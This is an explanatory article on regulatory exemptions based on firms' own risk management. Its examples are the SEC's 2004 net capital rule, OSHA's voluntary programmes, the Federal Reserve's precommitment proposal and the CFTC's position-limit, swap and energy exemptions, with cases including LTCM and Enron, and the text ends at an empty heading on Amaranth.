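# Regulatory exemptions based on a firm's own risk management

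## What is an exemption based on a firm's own risk management?

Regulators sometimes relax a rule for a firm because the firm has, or says it has, its own good methods for controlling the danger that the rule addresses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this in 2004 for the largest broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and on their own account. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let a firm with "robust internal risk management practices" use those practices, including mathematical models, to calculate the cushion against losses that it was required to hold. The SEC called this a "conditional exemption" from the usual calculation and expected it to reduce the firms' deductions for risk.

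The usual calculation was the standard rule, the requirement for firms without an exemption. The smaller deductions were the relief, or whatever an exempt firm gains. In other fields, relief can be fewer inspections, faster approval or a legal defence. A self-assessment is a firm's own judgement of its risks or controls, whether or not anyone checks it. Examples include a bank's estimate of how many borrowers will default and an AI developer's finding, under its own written safety framework, that a new model needs no extra safeguards.

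These exemptions differ in what the firm's risk management replaces and in who, if anyone, finds out whether it is any good. Many examples come from finance and are hard to follow without some financial vocabulary.

### Financial terms

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, such as customers' deposits, and partly with its own capital, which is chiefly shareholders' money and profits it has kept. Capital is a source of funding that the bank has already put to use. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against picturing it as money set aside for a bad day, although the Bank of England's public explainer *What is capital?* uses that picture. Capital is valuable because the bank does not have to repay it. When loans go bad, the loss reduces the shareholders' stake first, and depositors and other lenders lose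 nothing until that stake is gone. A capital requirement sets the minimum capital a firm must have.

Leverage describes how little capital a bank has relative to its assets. A bank with £4 of capital for every £100 of assets is highly leveraged, and it becomes insolvent once it loses more than £4. That ratio treats a government bond and a risky business loan alike, so regulators also use risk weights, percentages by which they multiply the value of each asset before applying the requirement. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* puts the appropriate benchmark for UK banks as a whole at around 13% of risk-weighted assets, counting only Tier 1 capital, the kind best able to absorb losses. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose a bank has £100 million of loans and a rule gives them a risk weight of 100%. At 13%, the bank needs £13 million of capital. If the regulator lets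 the bank use its own model, and the model produces a weight of 40%, the bank needs £5.2 million for the same loans.

Liquidity is the ability to make payments when they fall due. A bank can own more than it owes and still default, because depositors may want their money today while the bank's loans run for years. Capital and liquidity are therefore separate defences, but Farag and colleagues point out that trouble with one spreads to the other, because doubts about a bank's capital can make its creditors withdraw, and selling assets in a hurry to raise cash causes losses that reduce its capital.

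A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or an interest rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) describes the main types. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. An option gives its holder the right to do so without the obligation. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed monthly sum for one that varies with the oil price. A firm hedges when it uses these contracts to offset a risk it already has. For example, Southwest Airlines held derivatives that let it buy jet fuel cheaply in 2008, when energy prices reached record highs. A speculator may hold the same contract as a bet on the price, so a regulator that wants to treat hedgers more leniently has to know something about their business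 beyond the contract itself.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio is estimated not to exceed over a set period with a set probability. In 2004 the SEC set the period at ten business days and the probability at 99%, and required firms to multiply the result by at least three. If a broker-dealer's model gave a VaR of, say, $20 million, the firm would expect to lose more than that in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, and would have to deduct at least $60 million from its capital. The standard rule used haircuts, which are fixed percentages of the value of each security. If the haircut were 15%, a firm with $500 million of securities would have to deduct $75 million, whatever its model showed. VaR marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, but does not measure how large the losses beyond that point could be.

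An exemption also requires someone to watch the firms. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* distinguishes regulation, which sets the rules, from supervision, in which officials assess how well a bank manages its risks because no set of rules can anticipate every way of failing. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Federal Reserve 101* (2025), examiners require a bank to take corrective action if it manages risk badly or has too few financial resources. Supervisors therefore already judge banks' risk management, and an exemption lets a bank they judge favourably meet a lighter requirement.

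### Four forms of exemption

The form of exemption closest to the arithmetic above lets a firm use its own internal model instead of a fixed formula. The firm must still meet a capital requirement, and the regulator still chooses what to measure, but the firm calculates the number. The relief is a matter of degree, because the regulator can limit how far the firm's own view lowers the result. The SEC did this with its ten-day horizon, 99% confidence level and multiplier of three, and conceded that some firms might find these limits more cautious than necessary.

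A firm's process can also replace an official inspection. An employer can ask the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, to approve its site, and a team of safety and health professionals then evaluates it. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* says that an employer that passes is exempt from programmed inspections, which OSHA schedules in advance, for as long as it keeps its status. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces rules on chemical accidents, also grants an exemption based on OSHA's approval. The EPA's *Are OSHA Voluntary Protection Program facilities exempt from audits?* says that approved sites are exempt from audits chosen at random or because of their industry's accident history. The EPA can still audit them on other grounds, including a serious accident.

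*Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations* (Michael, 1996), a survey of US agencies, examines programmes in which the government relied on regulated firms to interpret and enforce rules themselves. Some agencies could offer a licence or permit in exchange. Agencies without one could still offer fewer inspections or a "safe harbor", an assurance that a firm that takes certain steps has satisfied an otherwise vague rule.

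Other exemptions remove the rule altogether because the firm counts as a "sophisticated" party. *The Enron Loophole* (Jickling, 2008) describes a US law passed in 2000 that freed many energy derivatives from most oversight by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, although certain provisions against fraud and manipulation still applied. One exemption covered contracts that two "eligible contract participants" made with each other outside any trading facility. These participants included financial institutions, insurers, broker-dealers, government units and professional futures traders, as well as businesses and individuals with assets or income above certain levels. The law was based on the presumption that such traders did not need the protection of government regulation.

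This is the loosest link between relief and risk management. A company qualified by being a certain kind of institution or by being rich enough, and did not have to show anyone how it measured or limited its losses. The presumption was also only that such a trader could look after itself. A trader's wealth does not show whether its losses could hurt other people.

In the remaining form, a firm accepts supervision that it could have avoided and receives relief in return. In 2004 the SEC offered such an exchange, letting a broker-dealer use its models only if its ultimate parent company agreed to supervision of the whole group. A parent with no other principal regulator had to let SEC examiners inspect its books, calculate group-wide capital every month and maintain a documented system for managing risk across the group. The SEC could then monitor companies whose troubles might spread to the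 broker-dealer. The firms got lower deductions, and the arrangement also helped those doing business in the European Union, which had told the SEC that they needed to show group-level supervision equivalent to Europe's.

The forms overlap. The SEC's scheme combined internal models with voluntary supervision. OSHA's is also voluntary, since an employer invites inspectors in once in order to be inspected less afterwards.

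### Who judges the firm's competence

Few of the historical schemes left firms as the sole judges of their own risk management. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, notes that even the looser term "self-regulation" covers a wide range, from private arrangements that make no use of legal rules to systems of delegated rules that the state enforces. Exemptions vary in the same way, most of all in the strength of the check on the firm's claim.

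In the weakest arrangement, only the firm judges whether its risk management is adequate. The exemption for energy swaps between eligible companies under the 2000 law came close to this, because it did not depend on any review of how either company managed the risk.

A duty to file documents is slightly stronger. Under the same law, electronic markets for energy contracts had to notify the CFTC that they were operating and supply what Jickling calls "very basic information" about their owners. A regulator may ask for much more, such as a full safety plan, and keep it on file without approving it. According to Michael, such reports let an agency follow a firm's conduct over time, require the firm to justify what it does, and allow the public to monitor both.

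A third party paid by the firm may examine the claim. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give the example of Massachusetts, where factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must have a state-authorised planner certify their plans for using less. Specialist auditors may do the job more efficiently than officials, and they let an agency do more with its budget. But they also have a reason to please the client, and Coglianese and Lazer think they are probably at least slightly more lax than government inspectors would be. The regulator then has to determine whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

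At a higher level, the regulator reviews the firm's process itself, as OSHA does in its site evaluations and the SEC does when it considers each application to use models. The value of such a review depends on when and how often it happens. Canada required fish processors to obtain approval of their food safety plans in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had less money, looked at plans only afterwards and visited fish processors once a year, while Department of Agriculture inspectors were present continuously in meat plants. OSHA re-evaluates its approved sites every three to five years, and a process can deteriorate considerably in that time. A process can also look better on paper than it is in practice because, as Coglianese and Lazer observe, firms have an incentive to treat planning as a paper exercise when an effective plan would cost more.

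The strongest check is for the regulator to test results. The Department of Agriculture required meat plants to run their own hazard controls, but it also set limits for E. coli and Salmonella and had samples tested against them. In finance, backtesting compares a model's past estimates with the losses that followed. The Bank of England runs stress tests to see whether banks could cope with an extreme economic downturn, because it holds that rules alone cannot guarantee a sound banking sector.

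Testing works well when bad outcomes are frequent or easy to sample. Testing meat for bacteria is already difficult, because inspectors can test only so many samples and some meat has to ship before the laboratory reports. Coglianese and Lazer note that no simple test exists for chemical accidents, which are already improbable, so a plant with poor controls may go years without one. Regulators can use a stress test to assess a hypothetical disaster without waiting for a real one, but the result is only as good as the scenario and calculations behind it. For rare and severe harms, regulators often have to review the firm's process instead.

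The ranking is also rough, since a diligent auditor who comes every year may learn more than an official who approves a plan once. In Michael's view, ordinary enforcement is still necessary at every level of the scale. Agencies have to verify what firms report, some firms will always find it cheaper to break the rule, and the majority who comply willingly may stop if they see competitors get away with breaking it.

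### Neighbouring arrangements

Many rules exclude small firms or small quantities. These exclusions differ from exemptions based on risk management because they don't depend on how well a firm manages its risks. OSHA's rule on hazardous chemical processes, for example, applies only to sites with more than a specified amount of a listed substance. The rule doesn't cover a site below that threshold, even if its managers are careless, because less can go wrong there. An exemption based on risk management may instead be limited to large firms. In 2004, the SEC let a broker-dealer use its own models only if it had net capital of at least $500 million and, before deductions for market and credit risk, at least $1 billion.

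In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a new product under relaxed rules while the regulator supervises. The trial runs for a limited time, usually with a limited number of customers. These limits contain the harm, so the firm can enter without first showing that it manages risk well, and the trial may be partly meant to find out whether it does.

An agency may also reduce the penalty for a firm that discovers and reports its own violation. This leniency is not an exemption, because the standard rule applied to the firm all along. Michael also distinguishes it from the incentives a firm earns by joining a programme, since the agency still has discretion over whether to pursue a violation.

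Exemptions are most easily confused with rules that require every firm to have a risk process, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. American meat and poultry plants, for example, must identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and record what they do when something exceeds it. The plants have wide freedom in how they do this, but they gain no relief by doing it, because the process is itself the standard rule. Such rules vary in how much they demand. Meat plants must carry out their plans, while the Massachusetts factories only had to write them, although about 80% of those in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. In 2004 the SEC made a risk process one of the conditions of relief, requiring broker-dealers that wanted to use their own models to have documented procedures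 for market, credit, liquidity, legal and operational risk.

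## Why might such an exemption work, and why might it fail?

### The case for relief

A firm usually knows more about its own hazards than an official who visits it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew in advance. The company's headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, normally for more than a week. Company inspectors could also use methods that officials had no legal power to use. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would dismiss a weak test result as an error and record the drug as full strength, so he tested them by slipping understrength samples in among the real ones.

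Coglianese and Lazer use this advantage to work out when regulators should rely on a firm's own planning. A rule that prescribes equipment suits an industry whose plants are alike and change slowly. Where plants differ and results are hard to test, as with chemical accidents, *Management-Based Regulation* finds a strong theoretical case for requiring firms to make their own plans. That case is for requiring every firm to plan, but the point about firms' knowledge applies equally to exempting some of them from a rule. The point would be stronger if firms' own estimates predicted their later losses or accidents better than the regulator's formula did, and weaker if outside auditors kept finding hazards that the firms' staff had missed.

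Fixed formulas also misprice risk. Suppose a rule requires $8 of capital for every $100 lent to a business, when a safe borrower warrants $3 and a risky one $15. The bank has a reason to sell the safe loan and keep the risky one, which pays more interest for the same capital. Parkinson (1998), a Federal Reserve official, points out in *Commentary* that raising the requirement may only strengthen the incentive to look for assets whose risk the formula understates. The Chicago Fed argued in 1996 that large banks' models were much better than the official risk classes, and that a formula detailed enough to match them would cost too much to administer.

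The same trouble arises outside banking. Health officials wanted Australian meat plants to wash their floors regularly, while safety officials wanted the floors dry because workers carried knives. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each plant could resolve this conflict more easily than the two agencies could agree on one rule. They also cite a result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that, beyond some point, making a rule stricter lowers overall performance because too many firms stop complying. A firm compares the cost of complying with the expected cost of not complying, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught. A stricter rule raises the first cost and leaves the second roughly unchanged.

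If this argument is right, firms should concentrate in whatever the regulator's formula treats most leniently, and should do so less once regulators accept the firms' own risk estimates. If firms then shift to whatever their own models treat most leniently, the exemption has only changed how they evade the rules.

Relief may also give firms a reason to spend money on better risk limits, audits and reporting, if those improvements earn them a lower requirement. If so, losses or accidents should fall after relief becomes available, compared with similar firms that could not get it. New manuals and committees are weak evidence of better controls. Coglianese cautions in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance* that pushing firms to manage better does not always change their environmental performance much.

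Finally, regulators never have enough inspectors. In the late 1960s the US securities dealers' own association inspected 45% of its members in a year, while the SEC inspected only 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. Ayres and Braithwaite report that even in nuclear power, American officials monitored only 1 or 2% of safety-related activities annually. An agency that trusts well-run firms can send its inspectors to the others, and its inspection records make it easy to check whether it does. But the government may keep the savings instead. Ayres and Braithwaite note that a legislature short of money may choose self-regulation even where it costs more than public enforcement, because the firms pay.

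### Enforced self-regulation

A firm may know about a hazard but not want to spend money on it. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that companies may be more capable than government of regulating their own conduct, but say they are "not necessarily more willing". They propose enforced self-regulation, in which the firm writes the rules and the state makes them binding.

Each company drafts rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, and unions and other public interest groups can comment. The company then sets up an internal compliance group, which does most of the inspecting, while government inspectors audit whether the group is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the company's approved rules is also an offence.

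In one version of the scheme, a standard rule applies to a firm unless the state approves the firm's own rules instead. The state can make the standard rule deliberately harsh where the people it protects have little influence, so that the firm has to justify any alternative. US mine safety law has worked in a similar way since 1977. A mine operator may ask to replace a mandatory standard with another method that gives miners at least the same protection. Officials granted about 600 such requests in the first five years, and each took roughly three person-days to investigate and approve. Mine operators also write their own roof support plans. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for failing to follow such a plan.

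### Precommitment

Enforced self-regulation still requires an official to judge whether the firm's rules are good enough. Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, two Federal Reserve economists, proposed a scheme for banks' trading losses that could avoid most of that judgement. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) set it out for public comment under the name "pre-commitment".

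A bank tells its regulator how much capital it will hold against trading losses, and that figure becomes its requirement. It then trades for a set interval, perhaps three or six months. If its cumulative losses exceed the figure, it faces a penalty that grows with the excess, which could be a fine, a higher capital requirement or a restriction on trading. Otherwise it faces no penalty and may choose a new figure for the next interval.

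The bank has to weigh the cost of capital against the risk of the penalty. Say that each extra dollar of capital costs it *c* for the interval, and that the fine is *f* for every dollar of loss above the commitment. Committing one more dollar costs *c* for certain and saves *f* whenever losses run past the commitment. The bank therefore keeps adding capital until

*c* = *f* × (probability that losses exceed the commitment).

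Suppose capital costs 2 cents per dollar and the fine is $2 per dollar. The bank then stops committing more capital when that probability falls to 1%. A bank with riskier trades has to commit more to reach the same 1%, without any official measuring its risk. The bank can also account for things a formula misses, such as how quickly its traders could sell in a falling market, and it saves capital if it gets better at this.

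The weakness is that a fine that suits one bank is wrong for another. By the same equation, a bank whose capital costs 4 cents would stop at 2%. Parkinson adds that the right penalty depends on each bank's investment opportunities, which regulators cannot observe either. Kobayakawa (1998), an economist at the Bank of Japan, tried to solve this with a menu of contracts meant to lead riskier banks to choose more capital. Parkinson thinks a regulator would need the same missing information to write the menu.

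Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, tested the idea on 12 hypothetical banks with insured deposits. They calculated how much the banks' shareholders gained from the insurance, which pays depositors if risky trades ruin the bank. With no capital rules, the gain was 69.0 in the model's units. A fine of $1 per dollar of excess loss cut it by 47.8, a fine of $2 cut it by a further 10.6, and a fine of $3 by only 0.8 more. The shareholders of a minority of the banks still gained a lot, and Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that these banks' trading would need more direct regulation.

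### The trial

Ten large banks tried precommitment for four quarters, from October 1996 to September 1997. Considine (1998), in *Pilot Exercise*, reported the results for the New York Clearing House, the bankers' association that organised the trial. Each bank gave its regulator a figure before each quarter and reported its trading profit or loss afterwards. The banks assumed that the only penalty for a breach would be having to disclose it.

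No bank breached its commitment. After the first quarter, Considine told American Banker's *In Focus* that the banks had been conservative because they did not want their peers or regulators to see them run through their capital. Yet the amounts they committed were generally well below what they estimated they would need under the new internal-model rule, which multiplied VaR by at least three. The banks took this as a sign that the rule required too much capital, and wanted precommitment to replace it.

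The trial could not support that conclusion. All 40 quarterly results were profits, ranging from 0.42 to 6.60 times the capital committed. As Parkinson pointed out, a bank that had committed nothing would also have passed. The results also included customer fees and dealers' margins, so a bank could have lost money on its own positions and still reported a profit. The trial showed that banks could name a figure and report against it on time. A real test would need quarters in which several banks lost money, and a penalty they expected to pay.

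By 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, was not actively considering the scheme. Parkinson favoured a compromise in which a bank could hold capital of less than three times its VaR, subject to a floor. If its losses exceeded the amount it had chosen, it would return to the ordinary rule for an extended period, presumably with a multiplier above three.

### Weak firms imitate strong ones

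Relief benefits a firm whether or not the firm deserves it, so weak firms have a reason to apply. In an invented example, relief is worth 10 to a weak firm, faking its way through the review costs 1, and the penalty for being caught is 20. If the chance of detection is *p*, the firm's expected gain from faking is 10 − 1 − 20*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. Officials would have to catch more than 45% of fakers to deter this firm.

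Now suppose that a penalty of 20 would bankrupt the firm and officials could collect only 8. The expected gain becomes 9 − 8*p*. Even a firm that is certain to be caught gains 1, so no detection rate deters it, and raising the nominal penalty to 200 makes no difference.

In both cases, officials catch the firm after it has benefited from the relief. If they catch it during the review, before granting relief, it never gets the 10, and the detection rate needed to deter it falls to 30% with the full penalty and 50% with the capped one. Checking first can therefore deter a firm that would have too little to lose from being caught later.

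Precommitment has this problem, since a regulator cannot collect the fine from an insolvent bank. For that reason, the Federal Reserve Board asked whether it should limit the scheme to well-capitalised banks. It also wanted the power to suspend penalties after extreme price movements that reflected wider economic instability, but asked whether the prospect of a waiver would weaken the incentive. It probably would, because a bank that expects a waiver whenever many banks fail together has less reason to prepare for the losses that would do the most damage.

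Any review will approve some unsound firms, but approval can still be informative. In a second invented example, 1,000 firms apply and 700 of them are sound. The review passes 95% of the sound firms (665) and 40% of the unsound ones (120). About 85% of the 785 approved firms are therefore sound, compared with 70% if officials had approved every applicant.

These proportions can worsen even if officials remain just as diligent. If generous relief attracts more weak firms, so that only half the applicants are sound, the 85% falls to about 70%. If the mix of applicants stays the same but weak firms learn what reviewers look for, so that 80% of them pass, it falls to about 73%.

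A researcher could test how well the review separates strong firms from weak ones by comparing approved firms with similar firms that officials turned down. If the approved firms suffer just as many large losses or accidents, the review is not separating them. The comparison has to include bad years, because a weak trading bank and a strong one can look the same in a calm market.

### The measure stops measuring

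When relief depends on a number, firms have a reason to improve that number in whatever way costs them least. Economists have measured underreporting by banks, but a bank can also improve its number without misreporting anything. Parkinson suspected that the flat multiplier of three encouraged banks to trade emerging-market currencies and debt, which are hard to sell in a crisis and might need a multiplier above three. In Kupiec and O'Brien's model, a bank facing penalties on risky securities could switch to equally risky loans, which the scheme did not cover.

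Officials may not notice when a bank's model underestimates its risk. The Federal Reserve Board conceded that nobody can estimate a 99% loss limit with much precision, and that backtesting has little power to expose even a substantial underestimate. Suppose a bank's losses exceed its estimated limit, or value at risk, on 2% of trading days rather than the 1% it expects. If the days are independent and an official objects only after five such losses in 250 days, the official will miss the bad model about 44% of the time and will wrongly object to an accurate one about 11% of the time.

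Comparing firms' reported risk with their losses should reveal gaming. If reported risk falls when relief begins to depend on it, but losses do not, the firms have probably learned to lower the measure without lowering the risk. If both fall and stay low through a downturn, the incentive has worked as intended.

### Outsiders bear the losses

A firm can measure its risks accurately and still take more of them than the public would want. Considine's report acknowledged that banks hold some capital for their shareholders' benefit, to absorb swings in income, while regulators require capital to protect the financial system from unexpected losses. A bank that honestly estimates how much capital it needs may therefore arrive at an amount that suits its shareholders but doesn't adequately protect the financial system.

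In Kupiec and O'Brien's model, one hypothetical bank did best for its shareholders by paying out all its initial capital as dividends and buying risky securities instead of making a safe, profitable loan. Its deposit insurance was worth 9.4 to the shareholders and cost them 1.9. A fine of $1 per dollar of excess loss did not change its investments, but at $2 the bank gave up the securities and kept its capital. Internal controls would not have prevented the bank's original choices, because those choices served its shareholders.

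Private and public interests do overlap. *Management-Based Regulation* gives the example of a food company, which will not last long if its customers know that its products make people ill. How much this protects outsiders depends on how quickly the harm shows up and whether anyone can trace it to the firm. If the objection is right, firms will take more risk under an exemption when insurers, taxpayers or neighbours would bear more of the loss. If firms took the same risks whoever bore the loss, the objection would be much weaker.

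### Officials come to depend on the firm

A firm can judge its own risks well because it knows things that outsiders don't, but this also makes its judgment hard for outsiders to check. An American drug company executive told Braithwaite that staff were instructed to answer government inspectors' questions but volunteer nothing. Braithwaite also found that drug companies kept some records that made clear internally who was to blame for a mistake, and others that obscured this for outsiders. An official who reviews a firm's process on paper may be reading the records that obscure blame.

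Relief can deepen this dependence if an agency stops doing its own inspections or calculations and its staff lose the skill to do them. Kupiec and O'Brien thought officials would need to know each bank as well as an insider did to set the right penalty for it, which would defeat the purpose of a scheme meant to be less intrusive. Close cooperation also risks capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed including public interest groups in the process to counter this, but they doubted such groups could ever find the resources to take part everywhere.

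Firms can come to depend on officials too, which is a point in favour of relief. A senior executive at an international drug company in Australia said that if the firm fudged its research results, it was the Health Department's job to find out. Precommitment was partly an attempt to return that responsibility to managers, who would have to choose the figure and answer for it.

An agency's record of refusing or withdrawing relief is, by itself, weak evidence of its independence, because an agency that never refuses anyone may have had only good applicants. It would be more informative to test whether its staff can reproduce a firm's calculations without the firm's help, or whether they would catch a deliberately flawed application planted among the real ones, as the quality manager planted understrength drugs.

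## How were commodity and derivatives traders exempted, and what followed?

US law has authorised caps on speculators' holdings of farm futures since 1936, and since 1974 it has required most futures to trade on a regulated exchange. Over about twenty years from 1987, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Congress exempted many large traders from one rule or the other. They often cited "risk management" as the reason but seldom examined how well a trader managed risk.

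### Exemptions from position limits

A position limit caps the number of futures or similar contracts that one trader may hold. Congress authorised these limits because it believed that excessive speculation could cause "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations" in prices. The first limit was 2 million bushels for wheat and other grains (Berkovitz, 2010, *Background on Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption*). After the Hunt brothers manipulated the silver market, the CFTC also justified limits by saying that a very large position can swing prices when its owner has to sell in a hurry. From 1981 the CFTC made exchanges set limits wherever it had not set its own.

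In 1993 the CFTC adopted a formula that based a trader's position limit on the size of the market, regardless of how carefully the trader managed risk. The limit could be 10% of the first 25,000 contracts outstanding and 2.5% of the rest, so a market with 225,000 contracts would have a limit of 2,500 + 5,000 = 7,500 contracts.

Hedgers, such as a miller who buys wheat futures against a promised delivery of flour, have always been exempt. The 1936 Act counted a trade as a hedge only if it offset a purchase or sale of the same physical commodity. Congress broadened the definition in 1956 to cover business that a firm expected to do, and in 1974 left it largely to the CFTC.

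In 1987 the CFTC decided that a hedge could offset risks outside the physical market. Later that year it let exchanges exempt "risk management" positions in financial futures from the exchanges' own limits. An applicant had to regularly trade or hold the underlying instruments, such as bonds, and show that it needed the exemption. The exchange decided each case and then watched for positions large enough to disrupt the market. None of the conditions that Berkovitz lists concerned the quality of the applicant's risk controls.

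The exemption with the longest-lasting consequences came in 1991. A commodity firm wanted to sell a pension fund a swap that would pay the fund if an index of commodity prices rose. To cover those payments, the firm would buy futures in the same commodities, and would need to hold more wheat, corn and soybean futures than federal limits allowed. The CFTC's *Risk Management Exemption From Federal Speculative Position Limits* (2007) does not name the firm, but Bjerga's *How Goldman Sachs started the food speculation frenzy* identifies it as J. Aron, the commodities arm of Goldman Sachs.

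CFTC staff accepted the futures as a hedge and later did the same for other swap dealers. The futures had to offset a specific price risk and be worth no more than that risk. The dealer also had to close the position before the delivery month, when manipulation is easiest. Officials could check these conditions against the dealer's books, which most later exemptions did not allow. But the limits were meant to protect prices, and these conditions protected the dealer from loss, since the market received the same large order whether or not the dealer was hedged.

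The pension fund could not have gotten the exemption itself, because it had no grain business to hedge. In the 2000s the wheat limit was 6,500 contracts of 5,000 bushels each. At $4 a bushel, a fund could hold up to $130 million of wheat futures directly. If it wanted $500 million, it could buy a swap from an exempt dealer, and the dealer would buy the futures.

In 2006 CFTC staff also gave relief to two index funds that had no swap to hedge, only a promise to investors that they would follow an index. The funds had to trade passively, use no borrowed money and leave before the delivery month. The CFTC reasoned that such a fund would not react to every piece of news or have to sell suddenly to repay a lender. In 2007 it proposed similar relief for pension funds directly. The proposal would have capped any single crop at 15% of the index, since traders might otherwise use a narrow index to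 evade the limits. The CFTC never adopted it.

### Swaps and energy contracts

The rule requiring futures to trade on an exchange covered any contract "in the character of" a future. An exchange keeps records of every trade and watches for manipulation, and its clearing house pays if a trader defaults. In the 1980s, banks and securities firms began dealing in swaps that served the same purpose as futures without these safeguards. The CFTC did not stop them, but a court could still have declared trillions of dollars of swaps illegal.

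The CFTC removed most of that danger with an exemption in January 1993. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, lists its four conditions. The parties had to be financial institutions, corporations, government units or individuals, with an asset threshold of $10 million. They had to negotiate the terms individually and consider each other's creditworthiness, and they could not trade on anything resembling an exchange. The creditworthiness condition came closest to a test of risk management, although it left each party to judge the other. Jickling judged that by 2000 the financial swap market met only the condition about who could take part.

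Officials sometimes mentioned competence. In a 1992 letter about options on farm products, CFTC staff referred to a dealer's financial resources and its professional expertise in managing the options. The staff relied on the dealer's own account of the facts, and they also limited its customers by wealth, with thresholds of $10 million in assets and $5 million in net worth.

Energy contracts received their own exemption in April 1993. To qualify, every party had to be in the physical energy business, negotiate the terms, and hold each contract until it expired.

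Enron had asked for this exemption in November 1992, when it was a gas company with a growing trading business. *Blind Faith* (Slocum 2001), a hostile account written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that eight other companies wrote in support. The CFTC's chairwoman was Wendy Gramm, whose husband, Senator Phil Gramm, had received campaign money from Enron. She left the agency in January 1993 and joined Enron's board five weeks later. She denied that the contributions had influenced her, and said that the exemptions followed from the statute and from a policy the CFTC had announced in 1989. Slocum treats a 2–1 vote on 14 January as the decision that exempted Enron. The CFTC's chronology dates the energy exemption to 20 April, three months after Wendy Gramm left, so the January vote cannot have been the final step.

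### Long-Term Capital Management and the 2000 Act

In May 1998 the CFTC asked the public whether it should attach more conditions to the swaps exemption, including some on capital, internal controls and reporting. The swaps industry, the Federal Reserve and other regulators objected, and Congress barred the agency from proposing new swap rules before the end of March 1999.

During that argument, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, came close to default. In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its main creditors together, and 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion to keep it going. In April 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets reported that LTCM had held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of capital, and that the banks dealing with it had not learned enough about its total risks.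 The group consisted of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

The exemptions were based on the assumption that sophisticated traders, such as the banks that dealt with LTCM, could protect themselves. LTCM's bets would also have lost money on an exchange, so the exemptions did not cause its losses. But they probably made the fund's size harder to see, because LTCM dealt privately with each bank and none of them knew how much the fund owed the others. A clearing house would also have required deposits that many of the banks had waived.

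In November 1999 the same Working Group unanimously recommended a law to settle the legal status of privately traded derivatives. It wanted Congress to exclude swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act, unless they involved physical commodities in finite supply. Slocum reads this exception as an explicit warning against deregulating energy trading. However, Jickling (2006), in *Regulation of Energy Derivatives*, reports that although the group thought continued jurisdiction over finite commodities was appropriate, it did not ask the CFTC to withdraw the 1993 energy exemption.

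Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. The act took financial swaps outside the CFTC's jurisdiction and kept farm derivatives on exchanges unless the agency approved an exception. Energy and metals fell between these two treatments, under section 2(h), which critics called the "Enron loophole". Section 2(h) exempted private contracts between eligible parties and electronic markets for "eligible commercial entities". To qualify as such an entity, a trader had to deal in the physical commodity or regularly provide risk management or hedging services to firms that did. The trader did not have to show how well it managed its own risks.

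For energy, the Act changed less than its nickname suggests, because the private energy market had been unregulated since it began, as Jickling points out. But the Act put the exemption in a statute, so only Congress could withdraw it. Until then, the CFTC could have withdrawn the exemption itself, as it had seemed to be considering in 1998.

### Enron

Enron spent $3.45 million in 1999 and 2000, by Slocum's count, on lobbying about energy futures and other issues. It had a risk control group, which it told investors in its annual reports was independent of the traders and monitored its market risks. In October 2001, about five weeks before Enron went bankrupt, its board set up a committee under William Powers to investigate its deals with partnerships run by its finance chief. Enron's chief risk officer was among the executives who were supposed to review those deals, and the committee found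 their reviews inadequate. Some of the deals were meant to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments, but the other party was relying on Enron's own shares to pay.

Section 2(h) had little to do with that fraud, which involved accounting. Slocum nevertheless argues that both the bankruptcy and California's electricity crisis would have been impossible under regulation. He counts one emergency requiring rolling blackouts between June and December 2000, before the Act, and 38 between the Act and the federal price controls of June 2001. But California's electricity prices had spiked before the Act passed, and many people blamed the half-deregulated market the state had designed. Most of the manipulation investigators uncovered also involved physical energy rather than derivatives. Even Enron's website, EnronOnline, did not count as an electronic market under the Act, because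 Enron was the buyer or seller in every trade.

Because of the exemption, regulators had no figures on the size of the market or on who was trading in it, apart from Enron's financial statements, which Jickling calls "extremely unreliable". Enron and other dealers swapped identical contracts back and forth to make the market look busy and to inflate their revenues. The CFTC could still act against manipulation, and in 2004 Enron agreed to pay $35 million to settle charges that it had manipulated gas prices, but this came too late to help anyone who had relied on the false figures.

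Enron's failure also provides evidence for the exemption. Enron was the largest dealer in the private energy market, yet Jickling found that its collapse had little effect on the physical markets. Critics had feared that the collapse of such a dealer would disrupt energy supplies.

### Amaranth

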